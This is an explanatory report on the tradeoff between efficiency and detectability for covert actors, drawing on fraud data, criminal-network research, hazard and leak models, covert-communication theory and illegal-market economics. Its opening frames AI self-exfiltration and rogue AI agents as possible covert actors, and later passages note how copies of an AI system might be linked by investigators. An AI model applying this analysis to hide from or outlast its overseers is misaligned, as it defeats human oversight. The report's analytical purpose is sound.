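# The tradeoff between efficiency and detectability for covert actors using AI

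## Hidden operations, scale and enforcement

A covert actor is a person or group whose work depends on others not noticing it, or not learning who is behind it. Examples include drug traffickers, companies that secretly fix prices, and people who run botnets (networks of hijacked devices that one operator controls remotely). A lawful firm can repeat a profitable routine, hire for it and automate it, but a covert actor who does the same leaves more evidence for investigators to find. Criminologists have therefore long expected illegal enterprises to trade some efficiency for safety. Software challenges that expectation because it lets a few people do the work of many, which raises the question of whether an actor hunted by the authorities must give up scalable automation to stay hidden.

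Artificial intelligence has made the question more pressing. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line, and one person can run many copies of it. That person pays no wages for the copies but needs compute, which means the specialised chips, and time on them, used to run or train AI models. The covert actor might also be the AI system itself. Self-exfiltration is when an AI system copies its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to computers its developer does not control. A rogue AI agent is one that operates outside the control of any person or organisation.

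### Two people and two hundred

Suppose two clerks at a large company invent a supplier, send invoices in its name and split the payments. The efficiency of their fraud is what it achieves per unit of time, money or labour. Its exposure is the traces it leaves and the people who know about it, through which someone could discover it, here a few invoices, a bank account and the two clerks. Its detectability is the likelihood that someone who can act against it will notice it in a given period. Detectability depends on both exposure and enforcement pressure, which is how hard auditors, banks and police look and what powers they have when they find something. Ten false invoices are more likely to be noticed at a company that checks its suppliers every month than at one that never checks them.

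With two hundred members, the same fraud involves thousands of invoices and moves money through many accounts. Some members will quarrel, resign or confess. The number of relationships between members can grow from one, in a fraud of two people, to 19,900. The organisers can keep most members ignorant of each other, but this slows coordination and loses some of the efficiency they recruited for.

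With the right software, the two clerks might issue as many invoices as the two hundred did. Only two people could talk, but there would be just as many invoices and payments. Whether automation helps the clerks therefore depends on how such schemes are usually discovered.

People often expose workplace fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, gathers cases from its members, and its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 of them from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and a smaller staff reduces that kind of exposure. But almost a third came from customers and vendors, whom a fraudster still has to deal with after replacing accomplices with software.

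In the same cases, the median loss was $55,000 with one perpetrator and $324,000 with three or more. Three people splitting the larger sum equally would get $108,000 each, about double what a lone fraudster takes, but six would get only $54,000 each, about the same as working alone. This is a rough estimate based on medians, and it doesn't show that accomplices cause larger thefts, since larger targets may need more accomplices.

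### Hidden, anonymous and resilient

People often say that an operation "got away with it" without saying how. It may have stayed hidden, so nobody able to act against it noticed. It may have been anonymous, so the victims knew something had happened but not who had done it. Or it may have been resilient, able to keep going or recover after investigators found it.

American intelligence law and military doctrine distinguish hiding an activity from hiding its sponsor. The US Defense Department calls the first kind of operation clandestine and the second covert, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018). Covert action in this sense has a visible public effect, as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba did in 1961. The Federation of American Scientists' *Covert Action Policy May Need Updating, Says CRS* notes that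 some special operations can be both clandestine and covert. Researchers who study criminal networks use "covert" in its looser, ordinary sense, for almost any group that relies on secrecy.

An operation can be resilient even when it is easy to detect. When a botnet floods its targets with traffic, the victims notice within minutes. But the hijacked devices may be in dozens of countries, their owners may not know that anything is wrong, and the operator may be able to replace the ones that defenders clean up.

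The distinction matters for the tradeoff because scale does not affect all three in the same direction. Two hundred fraudsters are harder to hide than two, but they are also harder to shut down, since arresting two members ends the small fraud and may barely slow the large one. An actor who grows may therefore become easier to detect but more resilient, so the survival of a large illegal operation does not show that it has stayed hidden.

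### From trace to disruption

Stopping an operation takes several steps. The operation leaves a trace, such as a payment or a log entry, and someone sees it and suspects wrongdoing. Investigators may then be able to connect the activity to a particular person or group (attribution), after which somebody may stop it (disruption).

Defenders can stop an operation at any of these points, which don't always come in that order. The clerks' invented company may fail a routine supplier check before anyone suspects a crime. A bank can hold a payment on suspicion alone. Police and security firms can carry out a takedown, a coordinated action that seizes or disables an operation's infrastructure, without knowing who rented the servers.

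Cases also stall between warning signs, detection, referral and conviction. In the cases ACFE collected, 84% of fraudsters had displayed at least one behavioural warning sign, yet the typical fraud lasted 12 months before detection. Victims referred 54% of cases to law enforcement, and 72% of those referrals led to a conviction, or about 39% of all cases. Some organisations that did not refer cases cited fear of bad publicity, and others cited internal discipline. Employers dismissed 68% of the perpetrators, so the fraud often ended even without a conviction.

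The gap between finding traces of an offender and identifying that person is hard to measure, because police statistics usually describe people the police have already identified. *How Long Do Offenders Escape Arrest?* (Lammers, Bernasco and Elffers, 2012) avoided this problem by using the Dutch national DNA database, since DNA can show that the same person was at two crime scenes even when nobody knows who that person is. The study covered every offender who had left DNA at two or more scenes between 2002 and 2009, a total of 4,430 people and 14,185 crimes, most of them burglaries and thefts. At the end of 2009 the police still had no name for 2,294 of these offenders, although they knew of the crimes and which ones were linked.

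The study then estimated what raised the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an offender still at large is identified. Each additional crime raised it by 19%. The increases compound, so four more crimes roughly double the hazard and ten more multiply it by between five and six. The seriousness of the crimes made no detectable difference. An offender who never repeated a type of crime had 2.84 times the hazard of one who always committed the same type. This may be because specialists become skilled, though Lammers and colleagues point out that versatile offenders may just be more chaotic.

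This is direct evidence that volume increases a covert actor's risk, from a sample that includes people who had not been caught. However, it concerns burglars more than organisations, and it counts only crimes that yielded DNA. Part of the 19% may also come from the linking itself. When the Dutch forensic institute tells the police that a new sample matches older ones, the police can pool the evidence from every scene, and one arrest then clears the whole series. This is correlated detection, in which finding one part of an operation helps investigators find the rest. An automated operation that repeats itself thousands of times could be especially vulnerable to it.

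### The operations missing from the record

Nearly everything known about covert actors comes from those who were caught. Researchers work from court files, seized servers and interviews with prisoners. Operations that stayed hidden provide no such sources, so the tradeoff between efficiency and detectability is harder to assess than the volume of evidence suggests.

Suppose police files for some type of crime contain ten small operations and five large ones. If there were 100 small operations and ten large ones, police found 10% of the small ones and half of the large ones, so large operations were more likely to be found. But the files would be identical if there were 20 small operations and 50 large ones, in which case police found half of the small ones and only 10% of the large ones. Distinguishing between these cases requires an independent estimate of how many operations there were.

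The Dutch data show that leaving out unidentified offenders can greatly understate how long serial offenders evade the police. Among offenders the police had identified, the average time from first recorded crime to identification was 26 months. When Lammers and colleagues also counted unidentified offenders, about 35% of all offenders were still free after eight years. ACFE's figure of 12 months for a typical fraud has the same weakness because it excludes frauds that were never discovered.

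Selection also occurs within a single case. Berlusconi (2013) used wiretaps, arrest warrants and judgments from an Italian province to study how the choice of court record changes the picture of a criminal group. The number of people and ties fell at each stage from wiretap to judgment. A researcher who has only the judgment sees a smaller group than the police heard on the wiretaps, which were themselves incomplete.

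Januar, Gallagher and Koskinen (2025), in *In the Shadow of Silence*, argue that the gaps in data on covert networks are not random. If they were, researchers could largely correct for them. Statisticians call data "missing completely at random" when the gaps have nothing to do with the network, "missing at random" when they depend only on the parts the observer has seen, and "missing not at random" when they also depend on the unseen parts. Standard software for analysing networks assumes one of the first two conditions. But a person who hides one relationship successfully is likely to hide others, and investigators with limited time concentrate on the suspects they already have. *Effects of missing data in social networks* describes another reason gaps cluster, which is that an investigator who misses a meeting misses every tie between the people who attended.

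The simplest version of the argument fits in one formula. For any two people, let x be 1 if they have a tie and 0 if they do not, and let d be 1 if the observer has failed to establish which. Then

Pr(d = 1 | x) = logit⁻¹(α + βx),

where logit⁻¹ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, α sets the general level of ignorance, and β measures how much better real ties are concealed than non-existent ones. If β is zero the gaps are harmless accidents. If β is 1, the odds that a real tie goes unrecorded are about 2.7 times the odds for a pair with no tie.

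Januar and colleagues tested the consequences on six recorded networks: four behind bombings by the militant group Jemaah Islamiyah, the Hamburg cell associated with the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a set of London gangs. They deleted 10%, 35% or 60% of the information according to different rules, producing 7,200 incomplete networks, and re-estimated the structure of each. When the gaps were clumped together, estimates of clustering (the tendency of two associates of the same person to know each other) were too low for most of the networks. In a further test on one of the bombing networks, they varied β itself, and the estimate of clustering was much too high or much too low depending on its value. On the same network, they also varied how well the best-connected people were hidden. As soon as those people became harder to observe than the rest, the network appeared much less centralised.

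A tightly run group whose coordinators are good at hiding would look much like a loose, leaderless one, so apparent looseness is not reliable evidence that a covert group sacrifices coordination for security, though analysts sometimes cite it as such. Comparative work that Januar and colleagues cite also found covert networks neither distinctively sparser nor denser than ordinary social ones, contrary to the related belief that they are sparser.

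De Moor (2018), in *Forensic DNA databases as data sources for criminological research*, added 16,092 unidentified people whose DNA had been found at crime scenes to Belgian police data on 73,837 known offenders from 2010 to 2015. This raised the number of people by 22% and the number of co-offending ties by 44%. A smaller comparison of crimes that serial offenders had committed together showed that the police data also made these groups look more local than they were. In the police data alone, 57% of the networks appeared to operate within a single judicial district, compared with 31% after the DNA data were added.

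De Moor also removed people from the combined network at random, to test whether the unidentified offenders were a random subset of it. Random removal lowered the average betweenness, a measure of how often a person links two others, but removing only the unidentified offenders left it almost unchanged. They were not a random subset and tended to be at the edges of the network, which is mildly reassuring for anyone studying its core. However, Ficara, Cavallaro and colleagues (2021) warn in *Criminal networks analysis in missing data scenarios* that leaving out even 2% of suspects may seriously distort the picture of the whole network.

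All of these corrections start from something investigators found. Januar and colleagues had to treat their six recorded networks as complete, and they set aside the problem of missing people, unlike that of missing ties, as intractable. The Dutch study used a database that never included offenders who left no DNA, and it dropped 4,431 of its initial 8,861 offenders because they had left DNA at only one scene.

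## Mathematical models of scale and exposure

Undetected operations do not appear in case files, so some researchers have studied the tradeoff with mathematical models. These models can show when size would be a disadvantage, which depends largely on whether risk grows faster than income as an operation expands. They cannot show how often police catch large operations.

### When a best size exists

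The following model is an illustration made for this report, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. An operation of size s, which could be a count of members, machines or shipments, earns s per year until the authorities find it, and nothing after that. The hazard rate, meaning the rate at which the authorities find such operations, is h + k·sᵃ. Here h is a background risk that every operation faces, and the second term grows with size. k reflects how exposed each unit is and how hard the authorities are looking. The exponent a sets how steeply risk rises with size. Doubling the operation doubles the second term if a is 1 and quadruples it if a is 2.

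The operator also prefers money now to money later, and discounts future income at a rate r per year. Adding up all future income, weighted by the chance that the operation is still running to earn it, gives an expected value of

V = s / (r + h + k·sᵃ).

Growth raises the top of this fraction in proportion to s, so everything depends on how fast the bottom rises. If a is less than 1, risk per unit of income falls as the operation expands, and V rises without limit. If a is exactly 1, V still rises with every increase in size, towards a ceiling of 1/k. Only if a exceeds 1 does the bottom eventually outgrow the top, and the best size is then

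s* = [(r + h) / (k(a − 1))]^(1/a).

The tradeoff gives covert actors a reason to limit their scale only when exposure grows faster than output. When exposure grows more slowly, the authorities still catch large operations sooner than small ones, but the large ones produce enough before then to make up for it.

With r = h = 0.05, k = 0.001 and a = 2, the best size is 10, and an operation of that size is worth 50. An operation of size 100 earns ten times as much per year but lasts only about five weeks on average, so it is worth about 9.9. Halving or doubling the size from 10 reduces the value only to 40. An operator who discounts the future at 35% a year instead of 5% does best at size 20. Doubling k, for example through heavier enforcement, reduces the best size by only about 30%.

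The result depends on the exponent, which nobody has measured for covert operations in general. The invented-supplier fraud described earlier suggests why it could vary. If quarrels and confessions usually expose such schemes, and each relationship between members adds some risk, the hazard grows roughly with the square of the number of members. If each false invoice adds a small risk, the hazard grows in proportion to the number of invoices, and there is no best size. If auditors are most likely to notice the fake supplier's single bank account, extra invoices may add very little risk.

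The model also assumes that discovery ends the operation permanently, which is wrong for a resilient operation. Suppose the operator can rebuild at once, at a cost of 10, each time the authorities shut the operation down. With the other numbers unchanged, the best size rises from 10 to 50, and the operator accepts a shutdown about every five months. It is therefore rational to run a large, conspicuous operation when rebuilding is cheap. Prison favors a smaller operation, because it adds a loss that the operator cannot undo by paying to rebuild.

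### Cells and correlated detection

An operator who wants a total size of 100 might avoid the penalty for growth by running ten separate cells of size 10. If investigators have to find each cell independently, the ten are worth 500, ten times the value of one. But if finding any cell exposes all of them, the first discovery ends the whole operation, and with ten cells it comes in about a tenth of the time it would take with one.

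| Arrangement | Hazard rate per year | Average life | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation of size 10 | 0.15 | 6.7 years | 50 |
| One operation of size 100 | 10.05 | 5 weeks | 9.9 |
| Ten cells of size 10, found independently | 0.15 for each cell | 6.7 years for each cell | 500 |
| Ten cells of size 10, where finding one exposes all | 1.5 for the whole group | 8 months | 65 |

Under fully correlated detection, nine extra cells add only about 15 to the value of the first, and adding more cells of this size could never raise the total above 67. Partial correlation also greatly reduces the total. If each discovery gives investigators a 10% chance of finding each surviving cell, and cells found this way lead to no others, the ten are worth about 368. At 50%, they are worth about 183. A modest ability to link cases can therefore help defenders more than a large increase in the chance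 of finding any one cell.

The figure of 500 assumes that the cells share nothing investigators could follow from one to the next, such as a supplier, a payment route or a piece of software. Copies of one AI system may not meet this condition. The figure also assumes that ten cells that never communicate earn as much as one organisation of the same total size.

### Leaks from large groups

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put a number on the risk that comes from people. He wanted to know how long popular conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed secret if they were true. In his model N people know the secret, each has the same small probability p of leaking it in a given year, and a single leak ends the conspiracy. For a group of constant size, the probability of exposure within t years is

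L = 1 − exp(−t·[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]).

The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the N people leaks in a year. To estimate p, Grimes used three secrets that had come out and assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of failing by the time it did. The first was PRISM, a surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which involved 30,000 people and was exposed after six years. The second was the Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis (6,700 people, 25 years). The third was misleading forensic work at the FBI (500 people, six years). The resulting leak rates were 4.09, 4.20 and 245 per million people per year, respectively.

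Grimes used the lowest rate, which favours the conspirators. At that rate, a group of 1,000 has a 4% chance of exposure within ten years, and a group of 10,000 has a 33% chance. With the rate from the FBI case, the chance for a group of 1,000 is 89%, so the choice of case affects the result far more here than a tenfold difference in size.

The original paper also contained a mathematical error. For groups that shrink as members die, Grimes put the current membership into a formula that holds only for groups of constant size, so the calculated probability of ever having been exposed rose and then fell. Within days, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that this probability can never fall. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk over time. In his example of 5,000 conspirators whose number halves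 every ten years, the original curve peaked at 12% after 14 years, whereas the corrected one rises to about 30% and levels off. The results for groups of constant size, including those above, did not change.

The corrected formula has another oddity: the expression in square brackets can never exceed 1, so even a conspiracy of a billion people would take about three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. For the same reason, the largest conspiracies that Grimes considered, with 400,000 to 700,000 or more members, all reach that level after a little over three years. If each person's risk added to the total, the largest of them would reach it in about one year.

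Grimes's paper, which people have cited as proof that large conspiracies fail, gives less support to the idea that covert actors should stay small. Up to about ten thousand members, the yearly risk in its formula grows almost exactly in proportion to the number of members, N. This matches the hazard model above with a = 1, where no best size exists. A larger conspiracy fails sooner, but if every member brings in the same income, it is still worth more than a small one. Growth lowers a conspiracy's value only if each member becomes more likely to leak as the group grows, for instance because organisers have to recruit people they trust less.

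Critics have mostly attacked the leak rate, p. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that three cases are too few and that the group sizes are guesses, since the 30,000 people counted as conspirators in PRISM are the NSA's entire workforce. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, added that the three cases have little in common. Researchers openly published the Tuskegee results in medical journals, for example. Hagen also objected that all three secrets came out, which makes p too high, while counting whole workforces makes it too low. Grimes acknowledged both biases and thought his estimate was still conservative, but three cases are too few to show which bias is larger.

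Hagen also discusses the philosopher M Dentith's objection that the people who revealed these secrets were not conspirators. Edward Snowden, Peter Buxtun and Frederic Whitehurst each discovered wrongdoing at an institution and reported it. Hagen partly defends Grimes, since all three worked in or for the institutions concerned. The estimate is therefore closer to the chance that someone near a secret discovers and reports it, which is also how employees expose many workplace frauds. But it fits criminal groups poorly. For the two hundred fraudsters, the lowest rate implies less than a 1% chance of a leak in ten years, which is hard to believe of people who might quarrel over money or face prison. Grimes also left out discovery by outsiders.

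### Hiding a signal in noise

Outsiders often search data for activity that stands out from the ordinary traffic around it. Information theorists have worked out how much can go undetected in one narrow case, where a sender transmits a message to a receiver while a third party, the warden, watches the channel to determine whether anyone is transmitting. Encryption does not prevent detection, because it hides the message's contents, not the fact that it was sent. The square-root law states that over n uses of the channel, the sender can transmit only on the order of √n bits without detection.

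"Without detection" has a precise meaning here. The warden can make two kinds of error, a false alarm and a miss, and their probabilities add up to 1 if the warden guesses without looking at the channel. In the law as stated in *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels* (2020), the sender must keep this sum above 1 − ε, where ε is a small number, so that watching the channel is barely better than guessing.

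*Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) explains that the law follows from the way random noise adds up. Over n uses, the total noise power grows in proportion to n, but its fluctuations grow only in proportion to √n. A warden who knows the average can subtract it, so only the fluctuations can hide the signal. The sender's total power must therefore stay roughly proportional to √n, and so must the number of bits, which is proportional to total power when the signal is weak.

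An auditor who checks only the number of invoices a company receives is in a similar position. If about 10,000 genuine invoices arrive independently each year, the total typically varies by about 100 by chance, so a few dozen false ones will not stand out. With a million genuine invoices, the typical variation is about 1,000, so ten times as many false invoices can go unnoticed among a hundred times as many genuine ones.

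This arithmetic also gives one reason to expect an exponent of 2 in the hazard model. When the signal is weak and the warden knows the noise level, the evidence from each use of the channel grows with the square of the signal's power, so if the power doubles, the warden needs only a quarter of the time to detect it.

The law assumes that the observer knows the noise level. Suppose the auditor can't predict the number of genuine invoices to within 5% at either company. A fraud of 500 invoices could then pass as ordinary variation at the smaller company, and one of 50,000 at the larger, so the hidden activity can grow in proportion to the genuine activity around it. Bash and colleagues report an equivalent result for radio channels. When the noise power fluctuates at random, the warden has no constant baseline, and the sender can transmit a number of bits proportional to n. Detection is also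 harder when the warden doesn't know when a transmission might take place, because the warden has to monitor a much longer period.

Some of this work may overstate the sender's advantage. In *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty*, He, Yan and Zhou (2016) criticised earlier analyses for assuming that the noise is at the level that makes detection hardest. A sender can't rely on that, so such an analysis does not guarantee any level of secrecy. Some kinds of randomness also do not help the sender. *Fundamental Scaling Laws of Covert Communication in the Presence of Block Fading* (2024) proved that the square-root law still holds when the signal's strength varies randomly from one block of time to the next and the warden uses the best possible test. This fading changes what the warden observes during a transmission, but not what the warden observes when the sender is silent. According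 to *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026), the sender can send more than the law allows when a mixture of transmissions could produce, on average, the same observations as silence.

Uncertainty can also hurt the sender. A sender who does not know a lower bound on the warden's noise can safely send even less than the law allows, and a covert actor rarely knows how well defenders have measured normal activity. Real defenders are in other respects worse off than the warden, who sees every use of the channel and applies the best test to all of it. They have an advantage over the warden when an operation leaves a distinctive trace, because one invoice from a nonexistent supplier can expose a fraud without statistical analysis.

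### The shape of a covert network

Once investigators find one member of a group, the group's structure determines how much else they can find. In *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009) asked which pattern of contacts best balances secrecy against the flow of information. They modelled the choice as a bargain between two parties, one seeking only secrecy and the other only efficiency.

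Their information score is 1 divided by the average number of steps between two members, as the formula in Nasution and Elfida (2011), in *Terrorist Network*, implies. It equals 1 if everybody can talk directly to everybody else. The secrecy score is the fraction of the group that is still unexposed after investigators have found one member and some of that person's contacts. *R/secrecy.R*, a program for analysing covert networks, gives it for a group of n people with m links as

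S = (n² − n − 2qm) / n²,

where q is the chance that surveillance of a member reveals any given contact. This version assumes that investigators are equally likely to find any member first. The best network is the one with the highest product of the two scores.

Three ten-member networks illustrate how the scores differ by structure. In a star, one central member is linked to each of the other nine. In a ring, each member is linked to two neighbours. In a complete network, every member is linked to all the others.

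| Structure | Links | Information | Secrecy if q = 0.25 | Product | Secrecy if q = 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 9 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Ring | 10 | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Complete | 45 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When investigators seldom see contacts, the complete network performs better than the star because its extra links reduce secrecy only slightly. The star performs better when investigators see every contact, since one discovery then exposes the whole complete network. The better choice generally switches at q = 0.5, where investigators have an even chance of seeing each contact and the two networks perform equally well. The ring is about as secret as the star but much slower, and it gets worse with size. In a ring of 100 people, a message needs about 25 steps on average to reach its recipient.

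The star's success depends on the assumption that its centre is no easier to find than any other member. Lindelauf and colleagues also considered the case in which well-connected members are more likely to be exposed first. With q = 1, the star's secrecy falls from 0.72 to 0.51, because investigators find the centre first more than a third of the time and so expose everyone. The ring's secrecy stays at 0.70, because all its members are equally connected. The star's product is still slightly higher than the ring's, at 0.29 against 0.25, but a ring with five extra links between opposite members reaches 0.32. This agrees with Lindelauf and colleagues' general finding that a reinforced ring or a wheel (a ring with a hub) is the best structure in this case.

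The secrecy score starts from the discovery of one member, so it measures how far detection spreads but omits how likely it is to begin, which matters a great deal for scale. A group of 200 can score as well as a group of ten even if investigators are far more likely to find somebody in it. Multiplying the two scores also gives them equal weight, which may suit neither a group planning a single attack nor one shipping drugs every week. Chuang and D'Orsogna (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Radicalization and Terrorism*, note that terrorists act much less often than urban criminals, and a group that acts less often has less need for fast communication.

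Real networks offer only weak tests of the theory. Nasution and Elfida point out that the bomb-making and support teams behind the Bali bombing each formed a complete network, and that a command team coordinated between them. That fits the model if contacts within each team were hard to observe. But the recorded structure of a covert group depends heavily on which ties investigators missed, as the deletion experiments on Jemaah Islamiyah's networks showed.

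### Hide-and-seek models

*A Game of Hide and Seek in Networks* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2019) models an opponent who responds to the network, whereas Lindelauf and colleagues gave investigators no choices to make. A leader designs a network of n people and picks a position in it. A seeker, who can see the network but not the leader's position, inspects one person and observes that person's neighbours. If the leader is among these people, the seeker wins and the leader incurs a penalty. Otherwise, the network loses the inspected person, and the leader benefits from everyone still connected to him or her.

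Isolated people are the hardest to find, but a leader who is isolated cannot lead anyone. Bloch and colleagues proved that only two designs can be best for a connected network of n people. One is a ring, where the seeker catches the leader with probability 3/n and a failed search leaves n − 1 people connected. The other has a well-connected core and a periphery in which each person has a single contact in the core. A leader who hides in the periphery is caught with probability only 2/n, but a failed search leaves n − 2 people connected.

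With 20 people, these probabilities are 15% and 10%. If the network's value is the number of people still connected, the core and periphery are always better. If value grows with the square of that number, keeping everyone connected matters more, and the leader prefers the ring unless the penalty for capture is very high (above 305 in the same units). As in the hazard model, the result depends on how quickly the benefits of scale grow.

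Bloch and colleagues also describe an earlier model by Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2008), which is directly relevant to correlated detection. If investigators find each criminal independently, the best organisation consists of isolated pairs. If they can get a captured member to give up others, the best organisation has one person who holds information about the rest. This limits what most members could reveal but makes one of them extremely valuable to investigators.

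Unlike a seeker who knows the whole network and searches it once, police usually have to discover the network as they go and can search again. Investigators with a partial map often rank people by how central they look. *Covert Networks* (Dey and Medya, 2019) studies how hard it would be for a group to rearrange its contacts so that its leaders rank low. Finding the smallest set of changes is computationally hard in general, but this gives investigators little protection when they rank people by number of contacts. In that case, a fast method never needs more than twice the minimum number of changes, and it usually came close to the minimum in tests on artificial networks. It was much harder to defeat rankings that also consider how well connected each person's contacts are. Neither result accounts for the risk that investigators might discover the new contacts.

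## Why illegal enterprises stay small, and when they do not

In the hazard model, covert actors have a reason to stay small only if risk grows faster than income. Peter Reuter's essay *The Organization of Illegal Markets* (1985), published by the US National Institute of Justice, gives the standard economic argument that illegality has this effect. Reuter and Jonathan Rubinstein had earlier studied bookmaking, loansharking and "numbers" (an illegal lottery) in New York. They found many small, short-lived businesses, and large parts of each market that newcomers could enter freely, whereas officials had claimed since the early 1950s that a single group controlled such markets in many cities.

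### Employees as possible informants

Courts will not enforce an illegal business's contracts, police can seize its assets whenever they find them, and everyone who works in it risks prison. That risk makes employees a threat to their employer. According to Reuter, police rank the people in a market by importance, and a minor figure can usually stay free by giving effective information about a more important one. An arrested employee can therefore trade what he knows about his employer for leniency, but the employer gains nothing by informing on the employee.

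An owner can try to buy loyalty with high wages, which raises costs. Intimidation is also expensive, because workers want extra pay for the risk of being punished by mistake. Relatives may be more loyal, but there are only so many of them. The owner can also divide the business so that few people know much about it, but then it needs more managers and cannot concentrate its work in one place.

Employees also worry that their colleagues will inform on them. Suppose each worker demands an extra $10 a week for every colleague who could do so. Five workers would cost an extra $200 a week, and ten would cost an extra $900. The numbers are invented, but they show how the cost of risk can grow roughly with the square of the group's size, as in the hazard model with an exponent of 2.

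Keeping work groups small means giving up economies of scale, and brewing is one of Reuter's examples. A vat's capacity grows with the cube of its diameter but its surface grows only with the square, so a vat that holds ten times as much needs less than five times as much metal. Reuter thought large, conspicuous breweries would be unlikely to survive if governments banned beer again.

The evidence on wages is less clear than the theory. In the mid-1970s a clerk in a New York numbers business might earn $200 a week, compared with about $175 for a bank teller in 1977. Reuter acknowledged that the difference was not striking, although the clerk probably paid no tax on the wages. Penalties for numbers gambling were low, so the risk premium may be much larger in the heroin trade.

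### Credit, customers and distance

Growth also requires capital. A lawful company can borrow because auditors check its books and courts let lenders claim its assets if it doesn't pay. An illegal business keeps few records, and no reputable auditor would vouch for them, so even a cautious, well-run one cannot prove to a lender that it is a good risk. Lenders therefore charge all illegal businesses a high rate, the safest borrowers drop out, and the rate rises further.

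Most illegal businesses must therefore fund their growth from their own profits. Reuter thought this might be the most important limit on their size, but its effect varies between markets. A heroin importer might double his capital with one successful deal. A numbers business grew more slowly because it had to hold reserves of perhaps six months' gross earnings in case many customers won at once.

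Customers also expose illegal businesses to detection, because they are numerous, have little loyalty and take few precautions. Most investigations of these businesses start with them. Advertising to attract more customers also alerts the police. Without advertising, whatever loyalty customers have is to the dealer they meet, and they may not know who supplies him. This makes the business hard to sell when its founder dies, retires or goes to prison, so it often has only its founder's working life in which to grow.

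When an illegal enterprise expands to other cities, more police forces might investigate it, and its employees become harder to supervise. A distant manager may take risks that the owner would not accept, because the manager has less wealth to lose.

Reuter argued that illegality makes businesses smaller than they would otherwise be, but he explicitly did not claim that only small ones survive. He did not quantify the separate effects. A trafficking organisation with hundreds of members could fit the theory if a lawful company selling the same product would employ thousands, so examples of large gangs do not easily refute it. The theory does not apply directly to price-fixing, because the companies are lawful and only their agreement is secret.

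Some of these limits have little to do with hiding. An illegal business that the police rarely noticed still could not use the courts or get bank loans. Its small size is therefore weak evidence that it gave up growth to avoid detection. Software that replaced accomplices would reduce the number of possible informants, but it would not provide credit or enforceable contracts.

### Efficiency, security and time

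Criminologists have applied similar reasoning to how illegal groups organise themselves. Morselli, Giguère and Petit (2007) described the choice between close coordination and limited contact as an efficiency/security tradeoff.

The balance between efficiency and security should depend partly on "time-to-task", the time between planning an action and carrying it out. Drug traffickers need regular deliveries and income, so their time-to-task is shorter than that of terrorists preparing a single attack. Researchers have therefore often used drug networks as the example of networks that favor efficiency, and terrorist networks as the example of those that favor security.

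Later work does not consistently support such a sharp contrast. Ünal (2018), in *An empirical analysis on illicit drug and narco-terror networks*, compared five drug networks in Turkey with five drug-trafficking networks affiliated with the PKK, an armed Kurdish group. PKK members held central and intermediary positions in the affiliated networks, so people from a terrorist organisation were also making the connections a drug business needs. Manzi and Calderoni (2026), in *A simulation approach to assess law enforcement intervention impact*, cite Ünal's work among the evidence against a categorical divide. Crossley, in *Strengths and vulnerabilities*, likewise notes that early researchers assumed secrecy would produce particular structures, but later research found a variety of them.

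Groups can also change over time. Terrorist networks tend to become denser as an attack approaches and members have more to coordinate. Bright and Delaney studied a drug network that police watched continually but never directly targeted, and found that its priorities shifted from security towards profit.

It is also hard to tell from a network's shape whether a group favors efficiency or security. If two associates of the same person also work with each other, information travels quickly, which suggests efficiency. But the three may be relatives who trust only one another, which suggests security. Researchers who infer a group's priorities from its shape can therefore choose whichever label fits what they find. The observed shape may also be wrong, as the experiments on incomplete networks showed.

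### A drug network before and after an arrest

A better test is to compare the same group before and after its risk increases, but investigators usually stop collecting evidence once they make arrests. An exception is Operation Cicala, an Italian investigation of a network that brought cocaine and hashish from Spain. *Come at the king, you best not miss* (Berlusconi, 2021) uses wiretaps and other court evidence from the case to examine the network before and after the arrest of a central member, known in the study as N3.

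N3 owned a transport company whose lorries carried many of the drugs. He had more direct contacts than anyone else in the network and linked suppliers in Spain with wholesalers in Italy. Anti-mafia prosecutors in Trento had him arrested in June 2009 as they closed their own investigation. Their colleagues in Reggio Calabria, who ran Operation Cicala, kept watching the rest of the group until July 2010. So the unusual data came from poor communication between the two offices.

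| | Before the arrest | First period after | Second period after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in days | 217 | 197 | 197 |
| People observed | 63 | 68 | 55 |
| Ties between them | 146 | 110 | 91 |
| Average contacts per person | 4.63 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Known drug consignments | 10 | 1 | 3 |

After the arrest, the network had fewer ties and depended less on a few well-connected people. High-ranking members had significantly more direct ties than others before the arrest, but not in the first period after it. In the second period, high-ranking members became more active again, but members were also relying more on indirect contacts. Berlusconi interprets these changes as a shift from efficiency towards security.

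The group remained active for a year, until police arrested most of its members, but its output fell sharply. Greater caution may explain some of the fall, but the group had also lost N3's lorries and its Romanian suppliers. Police had already seized half of the earlier consignments, which left the group with losses to recover. The number of recorded calls began falling in May, a month before the arrest. The data therefore show that a group can survive while producing less, but they do not show how much output it gave up to hide.

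Turnover makes the comparison harder because only 27 of the original 63 people appeared in the first period after the arrest. New members could have worked differently for reasons unrelated to police pressure, and the wiretaps may have missed some of their contacts. Berlusconi thought investigators had probably identified most of the recruits but could not rule out that they had missed some.

*Law enforcement disruption of a drug importation network* (Morselli and Petit, 2007) describes an earlier drug network that also became less centralised under intense police pressure. It adds that the network's flexibility, which researchers usually treat as a source of resilience, may have contributed to its downfall. A group that keeps reorganising while police are watching may give them new evidence each time.

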